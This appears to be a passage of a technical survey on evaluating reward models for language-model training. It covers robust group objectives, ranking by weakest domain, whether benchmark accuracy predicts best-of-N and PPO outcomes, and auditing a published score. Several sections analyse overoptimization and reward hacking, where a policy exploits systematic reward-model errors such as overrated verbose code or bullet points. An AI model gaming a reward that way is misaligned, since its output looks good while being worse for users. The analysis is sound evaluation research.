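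The evidence for the size of that gain is thin. Only about 31 of China's 309 questions were in the test set. At 70% accuracy, a score from that many questions has a margin of error of 16 points, and repeating the training doesn't make the test set larger. In some of the paper's simulations with two artificial groups, robust IPO overfitted and made larger worst-case errors than plain IPO. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their objective may be too cautious and lower average performance, and that it offers no significant advantage when the groups are equally large and equally difficult.

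Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, changed the evaluation instead of the training. They used votes from LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots, to choose among language models. A lottery answers each prompt with a model drawn at random according to fixed probabilities. An ordinary maximal lottery sets the probabilities so that no rival beats it more than half the time on the pooled votes. On LMArena it always chose Gemini 2.5 Pro, which left a considerable performance gap in some languages. The robust version maximises the win rate under the least favourable mix of languages, and it spread the probability over four models.

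On held-out votes, the robust lotteries raised the win rate in the worst-served languages and lowered it modestly in the best-served ones. Their win rates also dropped less between the votes used to build them and the held-out votes. The drop was about 6 points for the ordinary lottery and only about 2 for the most robust one.

The data for the smaller groups is sparse here as well. Of 37,109 votes, 26,172 were for English prompts and 2,565 for Chinese. The 23 models form 253 possible pairs, so each pair has about ten Chinese votes on average. In one of the sharpest reversals, Chinese, Polish and Russian voters preferred Gemini 2.0 Flash to Claude Opus 4 while English voters preferred Opus, but the Chinese result rests on five votes, which would be weak evidence of a real preference even if they were unanimous.

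*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models that take as input a code for the user and some of that user's earlier choices. In both of the paper's datasets, 15% of users have uncommon preferences. PAFO trains one specialist model for the majority and one for each minority, then trains a single model to reproduce the score gaps of the specialist that fits the user.

| Reward model | Personal-LLM: minority | Majority | All | DSP: minority | Majority | All |
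|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.7 | 87.9 | 83.2 | 31.5 | 78.8 | 71.7 |
| Personalised (P-RLHF) | 70.3 | 89.3 | 86.5 | 69.7 | 78.4 | 77.1 |
| Extra weight on minority | 73.3 | 90.1 | 87.6 | 72.7 | 76.4 | 75.8 |
| Trained further on minority only | 86.7 | 74.5 | 76.3 | 82.7 | 49.4 | 54.4 |
| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 88.7 | 74.5 | 78.7 | 78.1 |

The overall figures for the minority-only model follow from the 15% share. On DSP, the standard reward model's overall score of 71.7 hides its failure on minority users. It is right for them only 31.5% of the time, well below chance, because it applies the majority's preferences to people who want the opposite.

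PAFO raises minority accuracy on DSP by 43 points with almost no loss of majority accuracy, but most of that gain comes from personalisation, which raises minority accuracy from 31.5% to 69.7%. PAFO itself adds about five points. On Personal-LLM, its lead over simple reweighting is even smaller, at 75.0% against 73.3%. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 300 minority pairs, in which case that lead would be five pairs.

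The drop in average accuracy therefore varies a lot. Reweighting lost 1.3 points overall on DSP compared with the personalised model, and training further on the minority alone lost 23. PAFO lost nothing, probably because it can tell users apart. When two groups have opposite preferences, a model that can't tell them apart can only become more accurate for one by becoming less accurate for the other.

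### Objections to ranking by the weakest domain

The lowest domain score depends on how the domains are divided. Splitting a domain can never raise the minimum, because at least one part must score no higher than the whole. For example, Qwen1.5-14B-Chat scores 71.2% on RewardBench's Safety section, but the minimum within that section is 41.6% when the harmless prompts count as a separate domain.

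Letting a computer find the groups avoids relying on human choices. In *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier to sort a policy's training data into two groups whose rewards differed as much as possible, then trained the policy to do well on both. This can work in training, but in a report it would mislead in the same way as a domain defined from a model's errors. If nothing limits the groups, the worst one is the set of all the model's mistakes. Sagawa and colleagues similarly argue that objectives that guard against every conceivable change in the data lead to overly pessimistic models, prepared for situations that will never arise.

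Another objection is that a single unimportant domain can decide the whole ranking. All 21 models in the RewardBench 2 table have their lowest score in precise instruction following, so a ranking by worst-domain accuracy depends on just 160 prompts, 9% of the benchmark. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would rise from fourteenth place to a tie for fourth. This ranking is worse than one by plain average for a developer whose users never give precise instructions, such as to answer without the letter "u".

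The lowest domain score also doesn't reflect how much each domain matters. Gehrmann argues that what a reward model should measure depends on the application and on the policies of the organisation running it, and therefore doubts that general benchmarks are of much use. A developer can partly meet this objection by setting a threshold for each domain, such as 90% for safety and 60% for writing, and requiring the lower end of the score's confidence interval to clear it. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored 94.0% on 450 safety prompts, with a Wilson interval starting at about 91%, so it would pass the safety threshold. The developer can then choose among the models that clear every threshold by comparing their average scores, weighted by use.

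A formula from Khalaf and colleagues offers a middle course between the average and the minimum. Suppose the developer has estimated the domain weights $w_d$ but thinks that up to a share $\rho$ of the prompts could move to other domains. In the worst case, they all move from the model's best domain to its worst, and the expected accuracy is

$$\sum_d w_d\,a_d - \rho\,(a_{\max} - a_{\min})$$

as long as $\rho$ is no larger than the smallest weight. With equal weights and $\rho$ = 10%, Skywork's 78.4 falls to 73.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's 77.7 falls to 74.3. The two models tie when $\rho$ is about 5%. A developer who is confident of the mix to within 5% of prompts should prefer Skywork on these scores, and one who is less sure should prefer Gemini, although sampling error could easily move that threshold.

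## Checking whether scores predict the models trained or selected with them

A developer who picks the most accurate reward model may not get better answers or a better policy, because accuracy measures the reward model's choices on a fixed set of answer pairs, while selection and training search for the answers it scores highest. An answer can get a high score because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and searching more answers makes finding an overrated one more likely.

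### How a search finds overrated answers

Suppose a policy solves a coding problem half the time. One in twenty of its answers is a long, heavily commented program that fails on unusual inputs, and the reward model scores these programs above all other answers. It otherwise ranks right answers above wrong ones. The overrated programs make up a tenth of the wrong answers, so the reward model's pairwise accuracy is 90%.

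Best-of-N sampling returns a right answer if the N answers include at least one right one and no overrated program. The probability of that is

$$P(\text{right}) = 0.95^N - 0.45^N$$

where $0.95^N$ is the chance that no overrated program turns up and $0.45^N$ is the chance that all N answers are ordinary wrong ones.

| Answers to choose from | Chance of returning a right one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
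| 2 | 70% |
| 4 | 77% |
| 8 | 66% |
| 16 | 44% |
| 32 | 19% |

Using the reward model to choose among four programs works much better than picking one at random, but using it to choose among 32 works much worse. The model's accuracy is 90% in both cases. That score hides the failure because an overrated program appears in only one test pair in ten, but in 81% of the sets of 32.

Reinforcement learning also searches for high-scoring answers, and each round makes them more common, so a flaw that the reward model favors can go from 5% of answers to most of them. Researchers call it overoptimization when the reward keeps rising while the quality of the answers falls. Best-of-N sampling does damage only on prompts where the reward model is weak, but training changes parameters that the policy uses for every prompt, so a behavior that earns reward in one weak domain may spread to others.

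PPE measures this effect. For each of its program-checked prompts, Frick and colleagues sampled 32 answers from one language model, then plotted how often the reward model's top choice among K answers was correct, for every K from 1 to 32. On MBPP-Plus, a set of short Python exercises, many reward models overoptimized.

Length seems to be part of the problem. A rule that always prefers the longer answer gets only 31% of the MBPP-Plus pairs right, so the longer program is usually the wrong one. Two reward models also score below chance on these pairs, InternLM2-7B-Reward (44%) and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward (49%). When InternLM2-7B-Reward chose among answers written by Claude 3 Haiku, its average over five benchmarks peaked at 56.5% correct and fell to 46.2% when it chose from all 32 answers. Athene-RM-70B, the most accurate reward model in the comparison, fell only from 63.3% to 60.5%.

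### Predicting best-of-16 selection

The best evidence that an average score predicts anything useful comes from RewardBench 2. Malik and colleagues had Tulu 3 8B SFT, a small language model without preference training, write 16 answers to each prompt from seven benchmarks covering math, code, factual questions, reasoning, instruction following and chat. They then selected the answers that each of 113 reward models rated highest and scored them on the benchmarks. The reward models' average RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the average benchmark scores of the answers selected.

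Some domain scores also predicted benchmark results. The math score predicted results on math and coding tasks especially well, and Factuality had the highest correlation overall. Focus and Ties were weaker predictors, probably because none of the seven benchmarks tests those skills directly.

The result depends on the choice of language model. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger models, but more of these models' 16 answers were right, so the reward models had less room to make a difference. With the stronger models, results on different tasks no longer rose and fell together. The figure of 0.87 may therefore not apply to a strong language model on tasks it already mostly solves.

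### Nine policies and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether scores predict the results of training. They took nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench, used each one to label a preference dataset, as described earlier, and trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each resulting dataset with DPO. Of the 8,000 training prompts, 7,000 came from real chatbot conversations, 500 from a general knowledge test and 500 from a math dataset.

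For six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes comparing answers from the nine policies and three unmodified Llama models, without knowing which model wrote which answer. A Bradley-Terry model converted the votes into Arena scores, where a 38-point lead means winning about 55% of comparisons. The margin of error is about 10 points.

The untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 1178. In the table, accuracy on human votes covers six prompt categories: hard, easy, instruction following, code, math, and prompts with similar answers. Accuracy on program-checked answers covers five benchmarks.

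| Reward model | Arena score of its policy | Votes: mean | Votes: lowest | Program-checked: mean | Program-checked: lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 66.9 | 65.8 | 69 | 59 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 64.3 | 62.9 | 62 | 55 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 61.9 | 60.8 | 60 | 44 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 59.3 | 58.6 | 64 | 55 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 1189 | 60.4 | 59.3 | 61 | 54 |
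| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 61.7 | 60.7 | 61 | 52 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 56.3 | 55.8 | 56 | 53 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 61.3 | 59.0 | 63 | 57 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 59.6 | 57.7 | 61 | 49 |
| Correlation with Arena score | | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.17 |

With four of the nine reward models, the policy performed about as well after training as before. Correcting the Arena scores for answer length and formatting barely changed the ranking, so the successful policies didn't win just by writing longer answers.

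RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena scores. This is partly because the reward models were picked for their high RewardBench scores, so they differed little on that test. A narrow range of scores pulls a correlation toward zero but doesn't normally make it negative. The remaining explanations are chance, which can easily produce a negative correlation in a sample of nine, or developers fitting their models to RewardBench.

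Accuracy on the human votes predicted the results better than accuracy on program-checked answers, partly because the test and the outcome both consist of Chatbot Arena users' votes, and most of the training prompts came from the same site. A developer who wants a policy that solves math problems can't assume that accuracy on the votes would predict success at math as well.

### Does the weakest category predict more than the mean?

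Frick and colleagues also compared ways of combining the six vote categories. They rescaled the scores in each category to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across reward models, then took different quantiles of each model's six scores, from the lowest to the highest. Lower quantiles predicted the Arena scores better for nearly every metric. For accuracy, a low quantile gave the highest correlation, 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit any weak domain during training, so a reward model needs to be robust in every domain.

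The explanation is plausible, but nine policies are too few to establish it. With that sample size, the lowest score's correlation of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.29 to 0.96, which includes the mean's correlation of 0.71. Without InternLM2-20B-Reward, the two correlations are closer, at 0.80 for the lowest score and 0.76 for the mean.

None of the nine reward models had a really weak vote category. The largest gap between a model's best and worst category was about four points, and the categories overlap, since one prompt can count as both hard and math. As a result, ranking the models by their lowest score gives almost the same order as ranking them by their mean, and the two scores have a correlation of 0.98. The quantile result is therefore weak evidence about a reward model that is good at most things and fails at one.

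The program-checked benchmarks do include such a model, and there the pattern reverses. A reward model's mean score over the five benchmarks correlates at 0.60 with the Arena score, while its lowest score correlates at only 0.17. InternLM2-7B-Reward causes most of this difference. It scored below chance on code, the lowest result of any of the nine reward models on any benchmark, yet it produced the third-best policy, 26 points above the starting model. Without it, the correlation is about 0.65 for the lowest score, close to the 0.71 for the mean.

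At least two things could explain InternLM2-7B-Reward's success. The training data had no separate set of coding problems, so the model's weakness in coding had less opportunity to do harm. The voters may also have missed the harm, since people who vote on a chatbot's code may not run it and can prefer a program that fails its tests. InternLM2-7B-Reward agreed with human votes on coding prompts 63.5% of the time, its best result across the six categories. A policy trained with this reward model might write more convincing code that works less often, and its Arena score would not reveal that.

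### Why training results level off

Malik and colleagues used PPO for their training experiments, with 17 reward models and Tulu 3 8B SFT as the starting policy. They scored each trained policy by its average on nine benchmarks. The starting policy scored 54.1, and a published version trained with DPO on similar preference data scored 60.3. The 17 reward models fall into four groups:

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Policy after PPO |
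|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, trained on Tulu data or a mix including it | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| The same, but with flipped labels | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, trained only on Skywork data | 2 | 65.8 to 67.1 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

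The benchmark identified the reward models that were deliberately made bad. But its scores didn't help predict which of the nine reward models in the first row would produce better policies. Their scores span almost 19 points, while the scores of the policies trained with them are within 1.2 points of each other. The reward model that scored 49.8 produced a better policy than the one that scored 68.5.

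The reward models built on Llama have the highest benchmark scores but produced worse policies than any of the nine. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for PPO should descend from the same trained model as the policy. The gap remained when they repeated the runs with the Llama-based models under a looser limit on how far the policy could drift. Training the reward model on different prompts from the policy did less damage than building the two from different models. The same pattern appeared on RewardBench, RM-Bench and PPE, so it isn't specific to one benchmark.

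Correlations from this experiment depend heavily on which reward models one includes. Over all 17, the RewardBench 2 score correlates at +0.72 with the PPO result. Without the three models trained on flipped labels, the correlation is −0.72. The second figure is the relevant one for a developer choosing among published reward models, since nobody publishes one trained on flipped labels. Over the same 14 models, the score's correlation with the best-of-16 result is still +0.65.

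The Llama-based models were the best at choosing among the starting policy's answers, so their problem must have arisen during training. The policy may have moved toward answers that they overrated, or their scores may have given the policy too little to learn from. Either explanation is consistent with final results close to the starting score of 54.1.

Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of downloading the reward model. For developers who can't do that, a high average is still a good reason to try a reward model for best-of-N sampling, but for PPO the average is mainly useful for ruling out bad reward models.

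Liu and colleagues also compared RM-Bench scores with the performance of trained policies and found a correlation of 0.55, with a p-value of 0.07. If there were no real relationship, a correlation at least this strong would occur about 7% of the time. These figures imply a sample of only about a dozen, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to very strong.

### Whether a domain score predicts its own domain

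If domain scores are useful for choosing a reward model, accuracy on code should predict how good the policy becomes at code. The synthetic experiments by Wen and colleagues, which used one reward model in place of true human preference, allow a direct check. The table gives rank correlations between accuracy and how much of the possible improvement the policy missed. Higher numbers mean better prediction. "Other" is the highest correlation among the four remaining domains.

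| Domain where the policy was tested | Best-of-N: same domain | Best-of-N: other | PPO: same domain | PPO: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.53 | 0.68 (Chat Hard) | 0.35 | 0.61 (Safety) |
| Chat Hard | 0.68 | 0.66 (Safety) | 0.48 | 0.58 (Safety) |
| Code | 0.72 | 0.65 (Safety) | 0.53 | 0.46 (Safety) |
| Math | 0.61 | 0.34 (Chat Hard) | 0.15 | 0.31 (Safety) |
| Safety | 0.69 | 0.71 (Chat Hard) | 0.53 | 0.52 (Chat Hard) |

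For best-of-N sampling, accuracy on a domain is the best predictor of results on that domain, or close to it, except on Chat. Chat Hard accuracy predicts Chat results better, probably because RewardBench's Chat pairs are so easy that mediocre reward models score about as well as good ones. For PPO, Safety accuracy is the best predictor of results on every domain except Code. Skill at judging refusals doesn't explain why Safety accuracy would predict results on chat or math. The Safety section may simply be large and varied enough to give a less noisy estimate of a reward model's general accuracy.

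The experiment is limited because its ten reward models differed only in their share of flipped labels, which makes a model worse in every domain rather than in just one. Neither this study nor those by Frick et al. and Malik et al. compared reward models that were equal except in one damaged domain. That comparison would show directly how much harm a single weak domain does and whether the harm spreads beyond that domain.

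### Overoptimization at equal accuracy

With all domains combined, Wen and colleagues found that reward model accuracy and the policy's loss had a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for PPO. Policies trained with about equally accurate reward models still differed considerably.

To see what accuracy should predict, they considered a simple case in which a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. With $\sigma_q$ for the spread of true quality and $\sigma_z$ for the spread of the noise, pairwise accuracy is

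$$a = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{\sigma_q}{\sigma_z}$$

When best-of-N sampling picks a high-scoring answer, part of the high score is real quality and the rest is lucky noise. The real part is

$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_z^2} = \sin^2\!\left(\pi\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)$$

At 90% accuracy, about 90% of the apparent improvement is real. At 75% accuracy, half is real, and at 60%, a tenth. In this case, accuracy alone determines the share that is real, and a longer search always helps on average because a higher score means higher expected quality.

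The experiments didn't always follow this pattern. With one golden reward model as the standard, true quality hardly fell as the search grew longer. With another, it declined noticeably under nearly all of the imperfect copies, even though some were about as accurate as copies in the first case. Such a decline requires systematic errors, like the overrated programs in the coding example, which the search finds more often the longer it runs. Independent noise can't produce it. Two reward models can make the same number of errors on a test even if one errs at random and the other always favors the same kind of bad answer.

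A best-of-N curve on the developer's own prompts can show this difference if the developer can check the answers. The developer plots the true quality of the answer the reward model scores highest against N and looks for a decline. This requires only a few dozen answers per prompt and no training.

### Reward models that give too weak a signal

Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. Malik and colleagues cite a 2025 paper, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, in which Razin and colleagues found that the variance of a reward model's scores over a policy's answers also affects training.

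The reason lies in how reinforcement learning adjusts a policy. Suppose that for some prompt the policy gives answer $y$ the probability $\pi(y)$, which it calculates from an adjustable number $s_y$ for each answer through the usual softmax formula. Then the expected reward changes with $s_y$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial s_y} = \pi(y)\left(r(y) - \bar r\right)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward over the policy's answers. If all the rewards are close to the average, every one of these rates is close to zero and the policy barely changes.

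For example, say a policy gives a right answer half the time. One reward model scores right answers 1.00 and wrong ones 0.00, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both have 100% accuracy, but the first changes the policy 50 times as fast. Developers can fix a difference like this between two models by multiplying all of one model's scores by a constant, but that doesn't fix a difference between domains within one model. If a reward model's scores are far apart on chat and close together on code, training will mostly improve chat, even if the model is equally accurate on both.

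The variance also depends on the policy, because it is calculated only over the answers that policy generates. A reward model may give one policy's answers widely varying scores and another policy's answers nearly identical ones. This could contribute to the lineage effect in the PPO experiments, though Malik and colleagues did not test that explanation.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Generative reward models write out their reasons, so their reasoning can be checked as well as their accuracy. Lai and colleagues compared two of these models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, which had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks. They used each to train a Qwen3-8B policy in the same way, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on an average of general, science, coding and instruction-following tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

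| | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2, as pairs | PPE human votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: RRM-32B | 74.7 | 88.5 | 65.1 |
| Accuracy: Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 87.9 | 65.2 |
| Right choice, wrong reason: RRM-32B | 59.0 | 36.7 | 62.4 |
| Right choice, wrong reason: Qwen3-14B | 40.0 | 20.1 | 36.9 |

The lower two rows give the share of correct choices for which the reward model's stated reasons missed the deciding facts. To measure this, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair, based on the known label or on human annotators' comments. Gemini then picked out the deciding facts in that explanation, such as a calculation error, and checked whether the reward model's reasons included them.

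In one of their examples, a user writes that a presentation went terribly. One answer is sympathetic and uses bullet points, and the other is clinical. The reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic answer, but it does so because the bullet points make that answer easier to read. The choice counts as correct whatever the reason, but a policy trained with that reward model would learn to add bullet points, since they raise the reward whether or not the answer is sympathetic.

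Lai and colleagues multiply accuracy by the share of correct choices with sound reasons and call the product the fidelity score. On HelpSteer3, it is 30.6 for RRM-32B and 44.5 for Qwen3-14B. Across the policies they trained, fidelity correlated with the policy's average result at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark, while plain accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38.

Those figures overstate fidelity's advantage over accuracy. The comparison covers only seven policies, and RRM-32B has a large influence on the result because its accuracy was ordinary but the policy trained with it collapsed. Across the other six, for which Lai and colleagues list full results, the policy's average has a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy on HelpSteer3 and 0.90 with fidelity. Two of those six reward models were also trained specifically to give reasons that match Gemini's.

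Another weakness is that Gemini both wrote the reference explanations and judged whether other models' reasons matched them, so a sound reason missing from Gemini's explanations may count as wrong. When Gemini was itself tested as a reward model, it had the lowest rate of wrong reasons on all three benchmarks, at 1.6% to 5.6%. Lai and colleagues did check Gemini's judgments against those of human annotators. They also point out that other strong models have low rates, which suggests that most pairs have one main deciding reason.

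The method's most useful finding may be that a rise in accuracy can hide worse reasoning. When Qwen3-14B was trained on labels alone to choose the right answer, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of right choices with wrong reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%.

### Preferences that the test leaves out

A reward model can also be accurate about what most people want and still be wrong about what a particular user wants. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 2,830 questions on the arts, lifestyle and society. Each question comes with a list of points the person asking wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a chosen answer that covers those points and a rejected answer that avoids them.

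Human raters gave both kinds of answer high marks for factual accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. On the user's own criteria, the chosen answers averaged about 4.9 out of 5 and the rejected ones about 1.5. The best reward model, Gemini 3 Flash again, picked the right answer for 72% to 76% of the questions, depending on the subject. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model in the 2025 results for RewardBench 2, got 67% to 72%.

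These results are hard to interpret as a measure of personalization, because the main test gave the reward models no information about the user. They could beat chance only because the answer that suited the user also tended to be better in general. The ratings support this, since the rejected answers scored about 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on relevance and helpfulness. The benchmark therefore measures how well general quality predicts what an individual wants, and the results show that it is far from reliable.

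Ma and colleagues report that accuracy on their pairs predicts the results of best-of-N sampling and PPO better than accuracy on earlier personalization benchmarks does. They judged those results by the users' own criteria, which also separate the chosen answers from the rejected ones in the pairs. As with the votes in PPE, the test predicts well partly because it measures the same thing as the outcome. A developer who knows what the policy is for therefore has good reason to build a test from prompts and standards like those of its intended use.

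### Averages can hide failures in the policy too

Training a policy and measuring the result avoids many of these problems, but only if the developer looks at more than the policy's average score. Lai and colleagues tested their policies on eight benchmarks, and the table shows four of them. The first reward model learned from labels alone, and the other two also learned to give the right reasons.

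| Qwen3-8B policy | Math (AIME 2025) | Code (LiveCodeBench) | Instructions (IFBench) | Chat (Arena-Hard v2) | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.6 | 50.8 | 32.0 | 26.5 | 53.9 |
| Trained with the 8B label-only reward model | 58.3 | 47.4 | 30.3 | 53.1 | 57.6 |
| Trained with the 8B reward model that learned reasons | 64.2 | 51.5 | 26.9 | 59.5 | 59.7 |
| Trained with the 14B reward model that learned reasons | 67.2 | 49.4 | 31.6 | 60.2 | 61.7 |

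The label-only reward model raised the policy's average by 3.7 points, with a 26.6-point gain on chat outweighing a 9.3-point loss on math. The second policy has a better average and lost less on math, but it dropped five points on instruction following. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a nine-point drop is about three problems and could partly be chance. Still, a developer looking only at the average would call both policies trained with the 8B reward models improved, while a user with math problems or precise instructions might find them worse than the original.

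## Auditing a published reward model score

Few developers can train a policy with every reward model they are considering, so most start from published scores. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reward model from 2024, is a useful case to practise on. Four benchmarks have results under that name, and those results give very different impressions of the model.

| Test | Format | Guessing | Score | Margin | Lowest domain |
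|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Pairs | 50 | 93.1 | ±1.1 | Chat Hard, 88.4 |
| RM-Bench | Nine pairs per prompt | 50 | 70.1 | ±0.9 to 2.8 | Code, 54.5 |
| RewardBench 2 | Best of 4, plus Ties | 25 | 73.1 | ±2.4 | Precise instruction following, 42.5 |
| PPE, program-checked | Five pairs per prompt | 50 | 61 | ±0.8 to 1.9 | Code, 52 |

The RewardBench score comes from *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026), which copied it from earlier work. The other three scores come from the papers that introduced the benchmarks. The margins are for 95% confidence and are calculated from the published domain scores and sizes. Where the table gives a range, the smaller margin treats every comparison as independent, and the larger one treats all comparisons from one prompt as a single result.

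### What each score supports

The 93.1 on RewardBench is the plain mean of 94.7 on Chat, 88.4 on Chat Hard, 92.7 on Safety and 96.7 on Reasoning. It supports the claim that the model usually picks the better answer in RewardBench's own pairs. A very high category score also limits how badly the model can do on the subsets within it. Reasoning gives math and code equal weight, so if the model were perfect on one, it would have scored about 93% on the other. But the 88.4 on Chat Hard means 53 errors in 456 pairs, so the model could have failed all 46 hand-made traps.

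Liu and colleagues took RM-Bench's code prompts from the same programming problems as RewardBench, yet the model scores only 54.5% on them. The answers are different, because RewardBench pairs a correct program with a buggy one, while RM-Bench pairs two programs written by GPT-4o. On Hard comparisons, where style favors the wrong answer, the model scores 30.7% on code and 28.4% on math. The margins of error are at most 6 points for code and 4 for math, so chance can't explain why both scores are below 50%.

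Style explains only part of the weakness on code. The three difficulty levels count equally, so the model's average on Easy and Normal code comparisons must be

$$\frac{3 \times 54.5 - 30.7}{2} = 66.4$$

That is still far below its RewardBench result, although style never favors the wrong answer in these comparisons.

On RewardBench 2, the model ranks the right answer first of four for 68 of the 160 prompts on precise instruction following (42.5%). The Wilson interval runs from 35% to 50%, so the model is clearly better than guessing at 25%. The inequality that links the two formats also limits its accuracy on the same answers in pairs to at most 81%.

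The model's 52% on code in PPE has a margin of error of 2 to 4 points, which gives little reason to think the model does better than guessing. The score also makes the RM-Bench result more credible, because Frick and colleagues used different programming problems and answers from four other language models.

Comparing the tests skill by skill tells a developer more than comparing the overall scores:

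| Skill | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RewardBench 2 (best of 4) | PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | At least 93 | 54.5 | – | 52 |
| Math | At least 93 | 60.6 | 62.8 | 70 |
| Precise instructions | – | – | 42.5 | 61 |
| Safety | 92.7 | 95.7 | 93.3 | – |

Safety is the only skill in the table where every available score is high. The RM-Bench result also rules out a simple preference for refusals, because even if all the model's safety errors fell on the harmless prompts, it would still get about 88% of those comparisons right. RewardBench 2 can't rule this out. The right answer in its Safety domain always declines the request, so a rule that always preferred declining would score close to 100%.

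Frick and colleagues also trained a policy with this model's labels. It had an Arena score of 1176 (95% interval 1166 to 1185), and the untrained policy had 1178 (1168 to 1187). If the two errors are independent, the difference of −2 has a margin of about 13 points, and the trained policy would win between 48% and 52% of its comparisons with the untrained one. Training therefore made little difference to voters' preferences, if any. The experiment covered only one starting policy, one training method and mostly chat prompts, so it doesn't show that the reward model is useless.

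### Which differences are larger than the error

The model ranks first in the 2024 RM-Bench table, ahead of URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B (70.0) and Nemotron-340B-Reward (69.5). Even the smaller margin of 0.9 points is larger than its lead over either model, so the table doesn't show which of the three is best.

Duan and colleagues trained the Skywork model further and raised its RewardBench score from 93.1 to 93.6. The retrained model got about six more pairs right on Chat Hard, two more on Chat and one fewer on Safety, and its Reasoning score rose by 0.2 points. Only a paired comparison of the two models' results on individual pairs could show whether the gain is real.

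The model's scores of 73.1 on RewardBench 2 and 70.1 on RM-Bench can't be compared directly, because random guessing would earn a different score on each test.

The policy trained with Athene-RM-70B finished 40 Arena points ahead of the one trained with the Skywork model, a gap too large to be sampling error. The drop on code from at least 93% to 54.5% is also real, provided both scores belong to the same model.

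### Questions to ask, in order

The order of the questions matters because an early answer can make the later ones pointless. For example, if the score belongs to a different model, there is no need to calculate an interval for it.

1. Which version of the model and of the test produced the score?

An auditor needs to know a model's version as well as its name. Malik and colleagues list two versions of a larger Skywork model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, with averages of 75.8 and 75.3, but the later version scores 3.0 points higher on factuality and 3.3 points lower on math. Duan and colleagues don't give a version for the 8B model in their table, so the 93.1 may belong to a different checkpoint (a saved version of the model) from the one in the other tests.

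Benchmarks have versions too. Duan and colleagues' table lists the reward model ArmoRM at 92.2 on RewardBench's Safety section and 90.8 overall, while *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* lists it at 90.5 and 90.4. The September 2024 correction to the XSTest counts could explain the difference. This question also covers the benchmark's format, since best-of-4 and pairwise scores have to be interpreted differently.

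2. Which subsets does the score include?

The 93.1 score excludes Prior Sets, the older held-out data. If the model matched the best Prior Sets result in Lambert and colleagues' main table, 75.3, its overall score under the original formula would be 91.1. Dropping Ties from RewardBench 2 lowers this model's average only from 73.1 to 72.9.

3. What weights does it use?

Weighting RewardBench 2's domains by their number of prompts raises the model's score from 73.1 to 79.7, because it does best in two of the three largest domains. Its RM-Bench average falls from 70.1 to 60.0 with the earlier coding assistant's weights, which put 60% on code.

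4. How many pairs does each domain have, and from how many prompts?

RewardBench's 984 code pairs come from 164 problems, each posed in six programming languages. For PPE, Frick and colleagues sampled up to 128 prompts from the same benchmark for each of four language models, so one question can appear up to four times with different answers. In both cases, the number of pairs overstates the amount of independent evidence.

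5. What would guessing or a simple rule score, and what is the ceiling?

The rule that always prefers declining shows why chance alone is too weak a baseline. The highest achievable score can also be lower than it looks in a domain where a program checks the answers. PPE's GPQA benchmark consists of multiple-choice science questions, and a language model can reach the right letter through nonsensical reasoning. Frick and colleagues removed prompts on which fewer than 10% of the answers were correct, partly to avoid lucky guesses, but made exceptions for benchmarks with few options. Some of the "correct" answers may therefore be no better than the wrong ones, which might be one reason no reward model or judge in their table scores above 63% on GPQA.

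6. Does the test overlap with the training data?

RewardBench is the most likely of the four tests to overlap with the model's training data, because it was already public when Skywork released the model. RM-Bench and PPE are slightly newer but reuse many public prompts. RewardBench 2 is probably the least likely to overlap, since most of its prompts were unreleased. A tester can search the training data for exact and near copies of each test prompt, then rescore the model without the matches.

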